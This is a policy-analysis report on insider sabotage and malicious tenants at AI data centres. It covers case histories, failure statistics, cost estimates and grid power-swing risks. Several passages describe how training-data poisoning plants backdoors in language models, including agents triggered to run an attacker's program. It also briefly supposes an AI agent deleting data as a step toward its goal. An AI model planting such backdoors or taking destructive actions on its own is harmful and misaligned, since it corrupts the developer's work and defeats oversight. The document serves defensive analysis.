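# Sabotage and malicious rental of compute at AI data centres: threat scenarios and the case for cyber-security duties

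## How an AI data centre works and who has access to it

An AI data centre is a facility used mainly to train artificial-intelligence models or run them for users. It houses thousands of specialised chips and the power supply, cooling, networks and software they need. Someone with authorised access can sabotage the centre by deliberately disrupting, damaging or corrupting the facility or the work done in it. In malicious rental, a customer rents part of the centre's capacity in order to attack the facility, its other customers or people outside. How easily either could happen, and whether the law should require companies to guard against it, depends a good deal on how these centres work and who has access to each part.

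Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI data centres through satellite images and permits, counts buildings as one data centre when they are less than about 10 km apart and share a hardware owner or facility operator. The usual measure of size is IT power, the electrical capacity that the computing hardware needs, in megawatts (MW). Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, first in November 2026 with about 1,037 MW, ahead of xAI's Colossus 2 at 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI expects its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so the order of the three sites could easily be wrong.

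Data centres also need power for cooling. For companies such as Amazon, Epoch AI multiplies IT power by about 1.2 to estimate the whole facility's peak demand, which would bring New Carlisle to roughly 1,240 MW. The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill uses a similar measure as a size threshold, the rated IT load, which is the electrical power a data centre can supply to its computing equipment. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

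### From the power supply to the model

The physical plant is the bottom layer of an AI data centre. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* puts the power draw of a single rack of AI chips at 30 to 250 kilowatts, and any rack above 100 kilowatts needs liquid cooling. Industrial control computers, known as operational technology, run the pumps, chillers, switchgear and backup power supplies. The law firm A&O Shearman's briefing *Why data centers are high-value targets for cyber attacks* warns that tampering with the cooling controls could force a shutdown or overheat the chips.

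A data centre needs few staff once it is running. BIC Magazine's *Giga Energy approves $1B lease on a 60MW Texas AI data center* reports an expected 300 construction jobs and 24 permanent posts at a 60 MW site in Hunt County, Texas. If that ratio is roughly typical, most of the people who ever have authorised access to such a building are builders, installers and visiting technicians rather than its own staff.

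Each server holds several accelerators, chips that do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs). Help Net Security describes a standard cabinet of four servers with 32 GPUs between them, and at that density 100,000 GPUs would fill about 3,100 cabinets. Staff cannot operate that many machines by hand, so each server also has a small second computer, the baseboard management controller. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains that administrators use it to monitor a server remotely, restart it and update its firmware, the low-level software that starts the hardware. The controller sits on its own management network and works regardless of what the server's operating system is doing. It is indispensable for maintenance, but it also gives anyone with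 access to the management network a route into the machines that bypasses most ordinary security software.

Very fast links join the accelerators inside a rack, and a second high-speed network joins the racks. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a network at Meta in which messages between GPUs in different racks take seven times as long as messages within a rack, and messages between buildings take thirty times as long. Even so, a cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs has to span several buildings. Storage systems hold the training data, the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) and checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training).

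A scheduler, such as Slurm or Kubernetes, takes in jobs, finds free servers for them, starts them and cleans up afterwards. An administrator of the scheduler can therefore stop or displace other people's work without physical access to the hardware. The work somebody is paying for, a training run or a model service, runs on top of all these layers.

### Training and serving

To train a large model, engineers split the work over thousands of accelerators. At each step, every accelerator processes its share of the data, and the machines combine their results to adjust the model's weights slightly. No accelerator can start a step until all the others have finished the one before, as *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) explains. Because the accelerators work in step, large clusters may shed 80–95% of their electrical load in fractions of a second, according to *EasyRider*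 (2026). This synchronisation also means that one failed chip can stop the whole run. The engineers then replace the faulty machine, reload the last checkpoint and resume training, losing any progress made since it was saved.

A frontier training run lasts weeks and costs millions of dollars, according to *FailBench* (2026), and it fails often. Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,384 GPUs had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, or about one every three hours (cited in *MoFa*, 2025). Good engineering keeps the lost time small. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs spent 97% of its time on useful training, and Salpekar and colleagues report 95–97% for a Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs.

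Above that size, failures take up a large share of training time. With 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues put the interval between failures at 18 minutes and the recovery time at up to 10, which leaves 8 minutes in every 18 for training, or 44%. Recovery is slow partly because the machines must re-establish their connections after each restart, which takes 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. They propose dividing the cluster into groups of a few thousand GPUs, each with its own copy of the model, so that a fault stops only one group. In a test with 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall from 10 minutes to 3 and raised useful training time to 80%. The evidence that this method doesn't make the finished model worse is more limited, since it comes from runs on 256 GPUs.

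All of this engineering is designed to handle accidents, but it also limits the crudest sabotage. Someone who switches off one server delays the developer by only a few minutes. However, a deliberate fault can be hard to distinguish from the many accidental ones, and the accident record is a poor guide to what a determined person could do. Cooling faults caused only two of the 678 interruptions in Meta's tally for the 32,000-GPU job, but those faults were accidental. Deliberate damage to one cooling plant could affect a great many racks.

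Serving, also called inference, means running a finished model to answer requests. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) describes how Microsoft does it. A gateway receives the user's request, a load balancer passes it to a healthy machine with spare capacity, and a program called an inference engine, which holds the model's weights in memory, produces the answer. Faults tend to stay local because requests do not wait for one another as training steps do, and because the work may be spread over smaller groups of synchronised servers (*Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads*, 2026). Of 156 serious incidents between April and June 2025, about 96% affected a single endpoint, an address at which customers reach a model.

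That last figure needs care because its sample contains only incidents of grades 2 and 2.5 on Microsoft's scale, which runs from 0, the worst, to 4. The sample therefore leaves out the most severe outages, which would matter most to an argument about critical infrastructure. The victims do seem to differ, though. When a training run stalls, one developer loses time and money and the public may never hear of it, whereas users notice a stopped service at once and may have built their own products on it. The two kinds of work can also share a building, in which case a loss of power or cooling affects both.

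### Who rents what, and from whom

The operator, which runs the building, its power and its cooling, is often a different organisation from the compute provider, which rents out the computing. CNA's *Giga Energy signs $1 billion lease for Texas AI data center* reports that Giga Energy will own and operate the Hunt County site, which an AI cloud company has leased for ten years. The cloud company's customers will have a contract with a firm that does not run the building they depend on. In this report, a tenant is any customer that rents space, machines or computing time.

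Leases of bare space can be very large. Cleanview's *The Third-Largest Data Center in America* describes QTS Richmond, a 921 MW campus of 16 buildings in Virginia. QTS does not disclose its tenants, but Cleanview read 774 county permits and found Meta's name on five buildings and Microsoft's on four. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, reports a deal for a campus roughly ten times the present size of New Carlisle, if both figures refer to the same kind of power.

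Smaller customers usually rent something higher up the stack.

| What the tenant rents | What the tenant controls | What the landlord or provider keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Space (a hall, a building, a campus) | Its own servers and everything on them | The building, power and cooling |
| Whole machines ("bare metal") | The operating system and all software on the machine | The above, plus hardware ownership, the network and, normally, the management controllers |
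| Virtual machines (simulated computers, several to one real machine) | The operating system and software inside the simulation | The above, plus the software that divides the real machine |
| Containers (packaged programs that share an operating system) | The program and its data | The above, plus the shared operating system |
| Access to a hosted model | Prompts, settings and sometimes extra training data | Everything else, including the weights |

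Tenants further down the table control less and usually share more with other customers. Providers may split a single accelerator among several customers to keep it in use. Only software then separates these customers, and how much harm one can do to another depends on how good that software is. A bare-metal tenant has the whole machine to itself during the rental, but it gets much closer to the firmware, and another customer will rent the same machine afterwards.

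### What each party can see and change

An operator that leases out space can see who enters, how much power each hall draws and how warm it gets, and it can cut off access, power or cooling. It normally has no login to the tenant's machines, though its staff may have physical access to them. A&O Shearman argues that the operator remains responsible for the plant whatever the lease provides, which seems right in practice because nobody else runs it.

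*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of how compute providers could help regulate AI, finds that they already keep detailed records of customers and usage for billing. They can measure how much computing a large job uses and shut down an account, and they can probably tell large-scale training from large-scale serving. But when the study appeared, they could not check a tenant's code or data without looking at it directly.

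Providers see little of what their tenants run, partly because of custom and contract. A provider's administrators control the machines on which tenants' work runs, and some of them could often inspect that work if they chose to. Confidential computing, a technique that keeps data encrypted and isolated while the chip works on it, exists largely to prevent this. A provider can therefore remove a bad customer quickly, but it has little direct access to the evidence that would justify doing so, and stronger protection for honest tenants' secrets will reduce that access further.

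Tenants can see their own data, software and users. They decide which of their employees may log in and what each may change, and they are responsible if an employee's account is poorly protected. They cannot inspect the physical plant, the management network or other tenants, so they must rely on what the provider tells them about these.

The model owner is often also the tenant, but a developer may instead let a cloud company host its model for others to use, which puts the weights on machines the developer does not control. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma" in which users want their data kept private, model owners want their weights safe from sabotage, and operators need protection from hostile code that tenants might bring in. Commercial rivalry can make this problem worse. In May 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026)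 reported that Anthropic would rent more than 300 MW at Colossus 1 in Memphis. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* reported that the deal covered all of the site's capacity, with over 220,000 GPUs. SpaceX, the landlord, had bought Anthropic's competitor xAI that February.

Each of these organisations passes some of its access on to individuals. An insider is a person with authorised access to the facility or its systems, and the term includes contractors and suppliers' staff. (Guo and Tomlinson count autonomous AI agents as insiders too; here the word means people.)

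### Availability, integrity and the abuse of capacity

Security engineers classify harms to a computer system by the property they damage. One such property is availability, which means that the system works when people need it. Someone who takes a coding assistant offline by stopping the chillers damages its availability.

Integrity means that data and results are free of unauthorised change. Meta's engineers encountered accidental integrity failures when faulty chips returned wrong answers without reporting an error. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters in a model with two trillion suddenly jumped to enormous values. Salpekar and colleagues attribute 37 interruptions to numerical faults of this general kind. All 37 came from seven machines, and finding the cause took from several hours to several days. Someone who altered a model on purpose would presumably choose a less conspicuous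 change.

Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read something. In AI, the obvious breach is a thief copying the weights of an unreleased model. Such theft is relevant here only as a contrast to sabotage, since the thief wants a working model and leaves the owner's copy intact.

What follows concerns availability, integrity and the abuse of capacity. Abuse of capacity does not fit any of the three standard security properties of confidentiality, integrity and availability. When a tenant uses rented chips to attack a hospital or a bank, the data centre runs normally, its data are correct and its secrets are safe, so alarms that monitor the facility's own health have nothing to detect.

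An engineer who works for a tenant and corrupts that tenant's own training run counts as an insider, because the engineer's access comes from a job rather than a rental contract.

| Scenario | Who acts | Access at the start | Who suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider sabotage | An employee, contractor or supplier's technician | Authorised entry to the building, its controls, its administrative systems or a training run | The operator, the compute provider, tenants and the users of their models |
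| A tenant attacks the facility or other tenants | A customer, possibly under a false identity | Rented space, machines, virtual machines, containers or model access | The operator, the compute provider and neighbouring tenants |
| A tenant uses the compute against third parties | A customer, possibly under a false identity | The same rented access, with no need for more | People and organisations outside the facility |

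## Sabotage by insiders

Insider sabotage is deliberate damage or disruption by someone who has authorised access but acts without permission, such as an employee who wipes a training cluster out of spite. It should be distinguished from several other events that can cause the same loss and look similar when they happen, because they call for different precautions.

Theft falls outside the definition. In 2026 a US jury convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage and of stealing confidential AI technology. According to the US Department of Justice, he meant to benefit two entities under Chinese government control by helping to develop an AI supercomputer and custom machine-learning chips. An insider who steals in this way has a good reason to avoid causing faults, because they would attract attention.

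Unlike negligence, sabotage is intentional. An engineer who deletes a directory by mistake may cost the company as much as one who deletes it on purpose. Backups help in both cases, but clearer warnings and better training only help against mistakes.

An outsider who logs in with a stolen password is hard to tell from an insider, because the access records show the employee's account in both cases. But vetting staff does little to stop a password thief, and a company that mistakes the thief for an insider may dismiss the employee whose password was stolen.

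Sabotage by insiders can be loud or silent. Loud sabotage stops work, for instance by deleting files or shutting down machines, so it mostly harms availability. Staff notice within minutes that something is wrong, but they may not realise that it was deliberate. Silent sabotage mostly harms integrity, because it corrupts a model or its results while the machines appear to run normally.

### The cases on record

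ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, confirmed in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for "maliciously interfering" with the training of an AI model, as the BBC's *TikTok owner sacks intern for sabotaging AI project* reported. According to a translation of its statement quoted by Futurism, ByteDance said the interference took place in a research project of its commercial technology team and did not affect its commercial projects, online business or large models. Rogelberg (2024) reported in Fortune that ByteDance called social media claims of 8,000 affected GPUs and losses of millions of dollars "seriously exaggerated".

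ByteDance then sued the former intern in Beijing for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. According to TechNode (2024), the company alleges that the intern, a doctoral student, tampered with the project's code in June and July 2024 out of dissatisfaction with how resources were allocated. Insurance Journal (2024) notes that companies in China rarely sue interns, let alone for so much. No ruling seems to have become public.

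Almost everything known about this case therefore comes from ByteDance, which had a reason to play down the damage in October, when it had customers to reassure, and a reason to exaggerate it once it was a plaintiff. Accounts of what the intern attacked also differ. Insurance Journal describes the target as infrastructure for training large language models, whereas ByteDance had said in October that its large models were not involved. If the alleged dates are right, the tampering went on for weeks. The sabotage may have passed for ordinary bugs, or the company may have suspected something early and spent the time gathering evidence.

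A second Chinese case ended in a conviction. The OECD's *Engineer Deliberately Deletes 89TB of AI Data, Halting Company Projects* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, describes an algorithm engineer in Beijing who deleted 89 terabytes of AI models and training data. The deletion crippled the company's AI research, and a court sent the engineer to prison and ordered the payment of damages. The entry is an AI-generated summary, so its details may be unreliable. If it is accurate, the engineer wanted the server space for personal use. The deletion still counts as sabotage because the engineer destroyed the company's work deliberately, even if harming the company was not the aim.

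The Cisco case of 2018 has much firmer figures, although it didn't involve AI. The US Department of Justice's *San Jose Man Sentenced To Two Years Imprisonment For Damaging Cisco’s Network* reports what a former Cisco worker admitted in a plea agreement. He resigned in about April 2018. On 24 September he entered Cisco's cloud infrastructure, hosted by Amazon Web Services, and ran code that deleted 456 virtual machines behind WebEx Teams, a video meeting and messaging service. More than 16,000 accounts went down for up to two weeks. Cisco spent about $1.4 million in staff time on repairs and refunded over $1 million to customers. A judge sentenced him to 24 months in prison and a $15,000 fine.

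This case doesn't quite meet the definition of insider sabotage, though people often cite it as an example. He had left five months earlier and no longer had permission to enter, and he pleaded guilty to causing the damage recklessly rather than intentionally. He is better described as an outsider with an insider's knowledge. The case is still a useful guide to cost, because an employee with valid access could presumably have done at least as much damage. It also suggests that the number of machines is a poor measure of the harm. A few hundred virtual machines is a tiny installation by AI standards, and most of the expense came from the people who depended on them and the staff who had to rebuild them.

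None of the three people needed a foreign sponsor or an ideology. In the two Chinese cases, the reported grievance was about resources inside the company, a constant source of friction wherever many teams share scarce chips.

### Why sabotage can pass for an ordinary fault

Someone who wants to stop a training run can disguise the sabotage as one of many accidental failures. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected failures in 54 days of Llama 3 training, as well as 47 planned interruptions for maintenance or for changes to settings and data. Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected failures to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Software bugs accounted for 54 failures, and network switches and cables for 35. Automated systems handled nearly all the failures, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times.

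Newer hardware seems more reliable, but clusters have grown. For Meta's later job on about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. With eight GPUs per server, that is about nine interruptions a day, compared with nearly eight for Llama 3 on half as many GPUs. A saboteur who caused one extra interruption a day would raise the total by roughly a tenth, and a reliability team could easily blame the increase on a bad batch of parts.

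A failure's symptoms are also a poor guide to its cause. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* describes a system that identified 38,236 explicit failures (those with a clear error message) and 5,948 implicit ones (in which a job hung or slowed down without explanation) in three months. It also traces 92 failures in large jobs over one month, each with one of three common symptoms. Infrastructure caused 45 of them and mistakes in the engineers' own code or settings caused 47, and each symptom had both kinds of cause. Over the three months, staff also stopped jobs by hand 9,582 times to change code or data, so it is routine for an authorised person to halt a run and replace part of its code.

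Meta's and ByteDance's tables of failure causes have no category for deliberate interference, so a harmful setting planted by an engineer would probably be recorded as a software bug. ByteDance's recovery system removes suspect machines quickly rather than searching for the exact cause, because a stalled cluster is so expensive. Meta's diagnostic tool identified the faulty server in 97.8% of about 1,500 test failures, but identifying the server doesn't establish whether a person made it fail.

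Sabotage that stays within the normal level of faults cannot do very much damage by stopping training runs. Suppose a run on 10,000 chips saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes, which the ByteDance study treats as typical, and takes 10 minutes to restart. An average stop then wastes about 25 minutes, which costs around $10,000 if a chip rents for $2.50 an hour. A saboteur would need a long series of stops to do serious harm, and investigators could match their pattern with shift rosters and access records. ByteDance's engineers also treat human error as inevitable, so their system can return a job to an earlier version of its code when a new version seems to be at fault, which would undo malicious changes as well as mistakes.

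Silent faults are rarer and take much longer to find. Meta attributed six of the Llama 3 interruptions to silent data corruption, or chip errors that go unreported. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Google's estimate that one such event occurred every week or two during training of its Gemini models. In one case, ByteDance's engineers needed more than eight hours of offline stress tests to find the machines responsible.

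Salpekar and colleagues describe a way of identifying the chips responsible. They remove every source of randomness, run the same training steps several times on individual servers, and compare the checkpoints. A server whose checkpoint differs from the others is faulty. This works because broken hardware makes inconsistent mistakes. If an insider has altered the training data or code, every healthy server will produce the same corrupted result, so the comparison won't detect the tampering.

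### Corrupting a model through its training data

Unlike a faulty chip, which damages a model at random, an insider could aim for a particular effect. The most relevant experiments concern data poisoning, the planting of documents in the training data to change how the model behaves. The aim is often a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, so ordinary tests miss it.

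Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, asked how many documents this takes. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens, or word fragments, per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found efficient. The team mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to make the model write gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smallest sizes, and trained three models for each set-up, 72 in all.

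The backdoor didn't work with 100 documents, but 250 were enough in models of every size tested, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The measure of success was the rise in perplexity, which is roughly how improbable a piece of text is. A rise of 50 meant visibly degraded writing, and the trigger produced a rise of more than 200.

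These results suggest that a poisoner needs only a fixed number of documents, at least for simple backdoors. Earlier work had assumed that the poisoner must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to attack. The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training that turns a raw model into an assistant. There, the trigger made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the team increased the clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000.

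The study does not establish that 250 documents could compromise a frontier model. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, 31 times as many as the largest model the team trained, and Meta's two-trillion-parameter model is larger still. Writing gibberish on cue is also fairly harmless. Anthropic says in its account of the study that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as inserting flaws into code. The team also did not test whether the backdoors survive realistic post-training, the stages of refinement between the raw model and the product. In one of its smaller experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

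Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since tested directly, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, whether a backdoor survives later training on clean data. They poisoned the initial training text of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then used only clean data to turn each one into an agent that operates a computer through typed commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run an attacker's program on the user's machine when it met certain harmless-looking text. In 32 attempts at each prompt, the largest agent ran the program at least once for 92.7% of prompts, the middle one for 51.9% and the smallest for 13.1%. The poisoned agents did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks and almost never misbehaved without the trigger, so a normal capability test would not have revealed the backdoor.

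This evidence also has limits. A different kind of trigger worked on only 10.5% of prompts, even in the largest agent. The main experiments used 100 million tokens of poison (0.1% of a 100-billion-token data set), about 240 times as much as the 250 documents in the study by Souly and colleagues. The largest agent still misbehaved some of the time when the researchers cut the share to 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens. Success rose with model size throughout, which is worrying, but three small models are weak evidence of how a frontier model would behave.

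Both studies consider an outsider who plants text on the public web and hopes that a developer will collect it. An insider at the developer would have a much easier time. Anthropic argues that its results are of limited use to attackers because the hard part is getting a chosen document into the training set, but someone who manages the data can already do that. Hu and colleagues assume that post-training data is usually private and safe, which is reasonable for outsiders but not for staff. Souly and colleagues note that companies often obtain fine-tuning data from external contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate, and that researchers have studied this route less.

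Anthropic also considers poisoning somewhat favourable to defenders, because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned documents before the defender inspects the data and the finished model. That advantage shrinks if the attacker knows how the inspection works or can alter the data afterwards. These experiments are probably better evidence of the danger from insiders than from outsiders, though neither team designed them for that purpose.

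### What an interruption costs

A simple formula gives the value of the computing time that a developer loses:

loss = chips × hourly price × (hours since the last clean checkpoint + hours to recover)

A clean checkpoint is one saved before the sabotage began. Suppose a run uses 10,000 chips at $2.50 an hour each, or $25,000 an hour in total.

| Event | Hours lost | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Loud stop, including recovery | 6 | $150,000 |
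| Cooling out of action for a week | 168 | $4.2 million |
| Silent corruption found after 14 days, plus 6 hours' recovery | 342 | $8.55 million |
| Silent corruption from the first day of a 54-day run, plus 6 hours' recovery | 1,302 | $32.55 million |

Silent corruption found after two weeks costs 57 times as much as the loud stop, entirely because of the delay in finding it. The recovery itself may be no harder. Frequent checkpoints limit the damage from a loud stop, but they don't help against silent corruption if every recent copy contains the fault. The developer then has to restore a copy from before the corruption began, which requires knowing when it began and still having a copy that old. Checking the integrity of checkpoints therefore matters as well as saving them.

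By the same formula, the $1.1 million that ByteDance demanded would buy 440,000 chip-hours at $2.50 an hour, which is 55 hours on 8,000 GPUs or about 18 days on 1,000. The sum therefore isn't enough to tell whether the rumours about scale were right, and it may include staff time and other losses.

The calculation would have missed nearly all of Cisco's loss, which consisted of wages and refunds. It also leaves out the cost of a late product launch and does not account for undetected corruption, which harms the people who use the model. It can also overstate the loss, because engineers may be able to repair a corrupted model instead of repeating two weeks of training.

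### Access to power, cooling and building controls

Some insiders work only on the physical plant, including electricians, cooling technicians and suppliers' staff who service pumps and switchgear. Many of them have no login to the computers in the racks, so they would struggle to corrupt a model precisely. However, they may be able to halt every tenant's work in a building at once, which few software engineers could do.

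Checkpoints help less in this scenario because they preserve a training run's progress, but the operator must still repair the chiller or replace overheated chips. The time to recover, one of the terms in the formula, therefore grows. The 10,000-chip cluster loses $600,000 of computing for each day it stands idle, not counting the cost of new equipment. A service that answers users' requests may be able to move to another site if its owner has spare capacity elsewhere, but a training run that needs tens of thousands of closely linked chips will usually have to wait.

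Smaller interference with the plant could be harder to notice. While training Llama 3, Meta saw its training speed vary by 1–2% with the time of day, because higher midday temperatures affected how fast the GPUs ran. This natural variation did little harm, but it suggests that a building's cooling affects the computing inside it well before anything shuts down. It also suggests that a slight loss of speed has innocent explanations, which engineers will probably consider first.

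The effects may also reach the electricity grid. The Llama 3 paper reports that when tens of thousands of GPUs paused or restarted together, the site's power demand changed by tens of megawatts within moments, enough to strain the grid. Abruptly shutting down one of today's largest sites would cut demand by hundreds of megawatts, a much larger shock for the grid to absorb.

Responsibility is hard to assign because the developer bears much of the loss, but the operator hires the technicians and the operator's suppliers send their own staff. A developer that vets its engineers carefully may know nothing about the person who services the pumps. There seems to be no public case of an insider sabotaging the power or cooling of an AI data centre, so the argument for taking this threat seriously rests on the access these people have.

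### Hard cases

The definition of an insider should cover contractors with access, including both a technician with a key to the server hall and, less obviously, someone who writes fine-tuning examples from home. The home worker's examples go straight into the model. If they deliberately write examples to plant a backdoor, they are using access that the developer gave them to corrupt the work done in the data centre.

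An employee who acts under threat also commits insider sabotage, because the act is deliberate and uses authorised access. A court might well excuse the employee, and most of the blame belongs to whoever made the threat. The classification matters mainly for prevention, because background checks are meant to identify people with bad intentions or obvious weaknesses and may not flag an employee whose family is threatened three years later. Requiring two people to approve a dangerous action would still help, since the blackmailer would have to coerce both.

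Sabotage motivated by conscience is harder to classify. Suppose an engineer stops a training run because they believe it is producing a dangerous model. If the company has given the engineer authority to halt unsafe runs, doing so is part of the job, even if the engineer turns out to be wrong. Without that authority, deliberately stopping the run is sabotage under the definition, however good the motive. It seems better to leave motive out of the definition and consider it when the employer or a court decides how to respond, even if some readers find this harsh. Otherwise, investigators would have to judge whether the engineer was right about the model before they could say what had happened. Openness should also count in the response, because an engineer who stops a run and immediately tells everyone why has done much less harm than one who secretly corrupts it.

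Companies can avoid part of this problem by giving staff a legitimate way to stop a run, because some conscientious people will break the rules if that is the only way to act on a serious concern.

This section counts only people as insiders, but an AI agent with staff-level permissions can do many of the same things. If an employee instructs the agent to delete a rival team's checkpoints, the employee is the saboteur, using the agent as a tool. If an outsider takes control of the agent, perhaps through a backdoor like the one that Hu and colleagues planted, the event resembles the use of a stolen password, because someone with no right to the access is using it. An agent might also destroy data without being told to. Nobody then has the intent that sabotage requires, but "accident" seems too mild a word if the agent pursued the deletion as a step towards some goal. Limits on what a single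 account can delete would reduce the damage in all of these situations.

### How often it happens

Nobody seems to publish a count of insider sabotage cases at AI data centres, and the known cases are too few to support an estimate. They are an accusation by ByteDance that no court is publicly known to have ruled on, a conviction in Beijing, and an American case that involved neither AI nor a current employee.

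These cases are also a poor sample because of how they became public. TechNode reports that ByteDance dismissed its intern in August 2024 and confirmed the affair only in October, after rumours had spread on social media. Without the rumours, it might never have said anything. A company that catches a saboteur has reasons to keep quiet, since the news would worry its customers and embarrass its managers. The OECD's monitor can't correct for this if the incidents never reach the press.

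Silent sabotage is even less likely to appear in the record, because somebody has to notice the corruption, trace it to a person rather than a faulty chip or an ordinary bug, and then make it public. No confirmed case of an insider silently corrupting a major AI model seems to have come to light. This is only weak evidence that such sabotage is rare. People with grudges tend to talk and large companies tend to leak, but engineers can take days to trace even accidental corruption, which nobody is trying to hide.

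## Tenants who attack the facility or its other tenants

A tenant can rent capacity and use ordinary customer access to harm the facility or its other tenants, without needing a stolen password or an accomplice on the staff. Tenants of an AI data centre usually share an electrical supply, so a large tenant can disturb everyone's power. Many also share machines, where a flaw in the software or the chip may let one tenant interfere with another.

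### Telling an attack from heavy use

A customer can deliberately slow down others on the same computer by starving them of access to memory. *Memory DoS Attacks in Multi-tenant Clouds* (2016) describes this attack and cites research on similar ones from as early as 2007. A customer running a very demanding program can cause the same slowdown without meaning to, so the slowdown alone is poor evidence of intent.

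Legitimate training jobs also cause large swings in electricity demand, so an investigator would have to look at what the job achieved. A real training run produces a model that improves and checkpoints that its owner keeps. A job looks suspicious if it alternates between full power and near idleness for hours without improving its model. Jobs from supposedly unrelated accounts also look suspicious if their power use rises and falls at the same times, because jobs that exchange no data have no technical reason to be synchronised.

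The customer's response to a warning may be the most useful evidence. An honest tenant whose job disturbs the power supply will probably accept a power limit, even if it complains about the price, whereas an attacker would try to get around it. None of this evidence is conclusive. Compute providers can see little of their tenants' code, so they would often have to judge from power readings, scheduler logs and billing records.

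Intent is easier to establish when a tenant breaks into another tenant's workload, because an ordinary training job doesn't need code that escapes from its container. However, a security researcher might run such code to test the provider's defences.

### Why demand rises and falls together

*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), by a team from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, describes how normal training makes a site's power demand swing, using readings from a large training job. In each training step, the GPUs first calculate, drawing close to their maximum power, and then exchange results, drawing little more than when idle. Because the GPUs do this in sync, their swings add up. The cycle may take less than a second or tens of seconds, depending on the job, and in the largest jobs the swing can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts.

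Serving models to users draws much steadier power. *Rented Oscillations* (2026), a study of attacks in which tenants synchronise their workloads, treats this load as almost constant, because requests arrive independently and thousands of small bursts of power average out. The power swings of separate training jobs also partly cancel out, because each job has its own rhythm and starting time. The combined swing of 100 equal jobs is typically about ten times that of one job if their rhythms are unrelated, but it would be 100 times as large if somebody aligned them perfectly.

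The speed of the power swings matters as well as their size. Parts of an electricity grid have natural frequencies, and small swings repeated at one of those frequencies can build into large oscillations. Choukse and colleagues found that the power swings in their training job were concentrated between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second, a range in which long transmission lines and neighbouring generators can oscillate. The shafts of large steam turbines have higher natural frequencies, from about 7 cycles per second upwards, and prolonged vibration at those frequencies could crack them.

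For a sense of scale, they point to an incident in January 2019, when an unstable power-plant unit in Florida set off an oscillation across the grid. The unit's output swung by about 200 MW, and the oscillation ended only when operators took the unit out of service. It caused no serious disruption. The largest training jobs could make a data centre's power demand swing by more than 200 MW.

This is good evidence that the basic mechanism is real, since it occurs without malice. It also gives operators a strong commercial reason to smooth their demand, even if they don't worry about attackers.

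### How far one tenant can move a site's demand

Suppose a tenant holds 20 MW of a 100 MW site, and its draw can vary between 30% and 100% of that share. The amount by which it can move the site's demand is:

swing = 20 MW × (1.00 − 0.30) = 14 MW

If the other tenants draw a steady 80 MW, the site's total moves between 86 and 100 MW, a swing of 14 MW. This assumes that the tenant's draw falls to 30% of its 20 MW share. If it fell to 10%, the swing would be 18 MW.

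Utilities may limit how much demand can change over short periods. Choukse and colleagues give the example of a utility that allows a job drawing 100 MW to vary rapidly by up to 10 MW. If the same 10 MW limit applied to this whole site, a customer with a fifth of the capacity could exceed it alone.

One remedy is a power floor, which makes a GPU keep drawing a minimum amount of power when it has no work to do. NVIDIA's GB200 chips have this feature. If the tenant's load were all GB200s, a floor of 50% would cut the swing to 10 MW, and the highest available setting, 90%, would cut it to 2 MW. The chips can briefly exceed their rated power by at least 10%, so the actual swing at the 90% setting would be nearer 4 MW. A floor wastes electricity, though. In a simulation based on the team's real training job, the 90% setting raised energy use by 10.5%.

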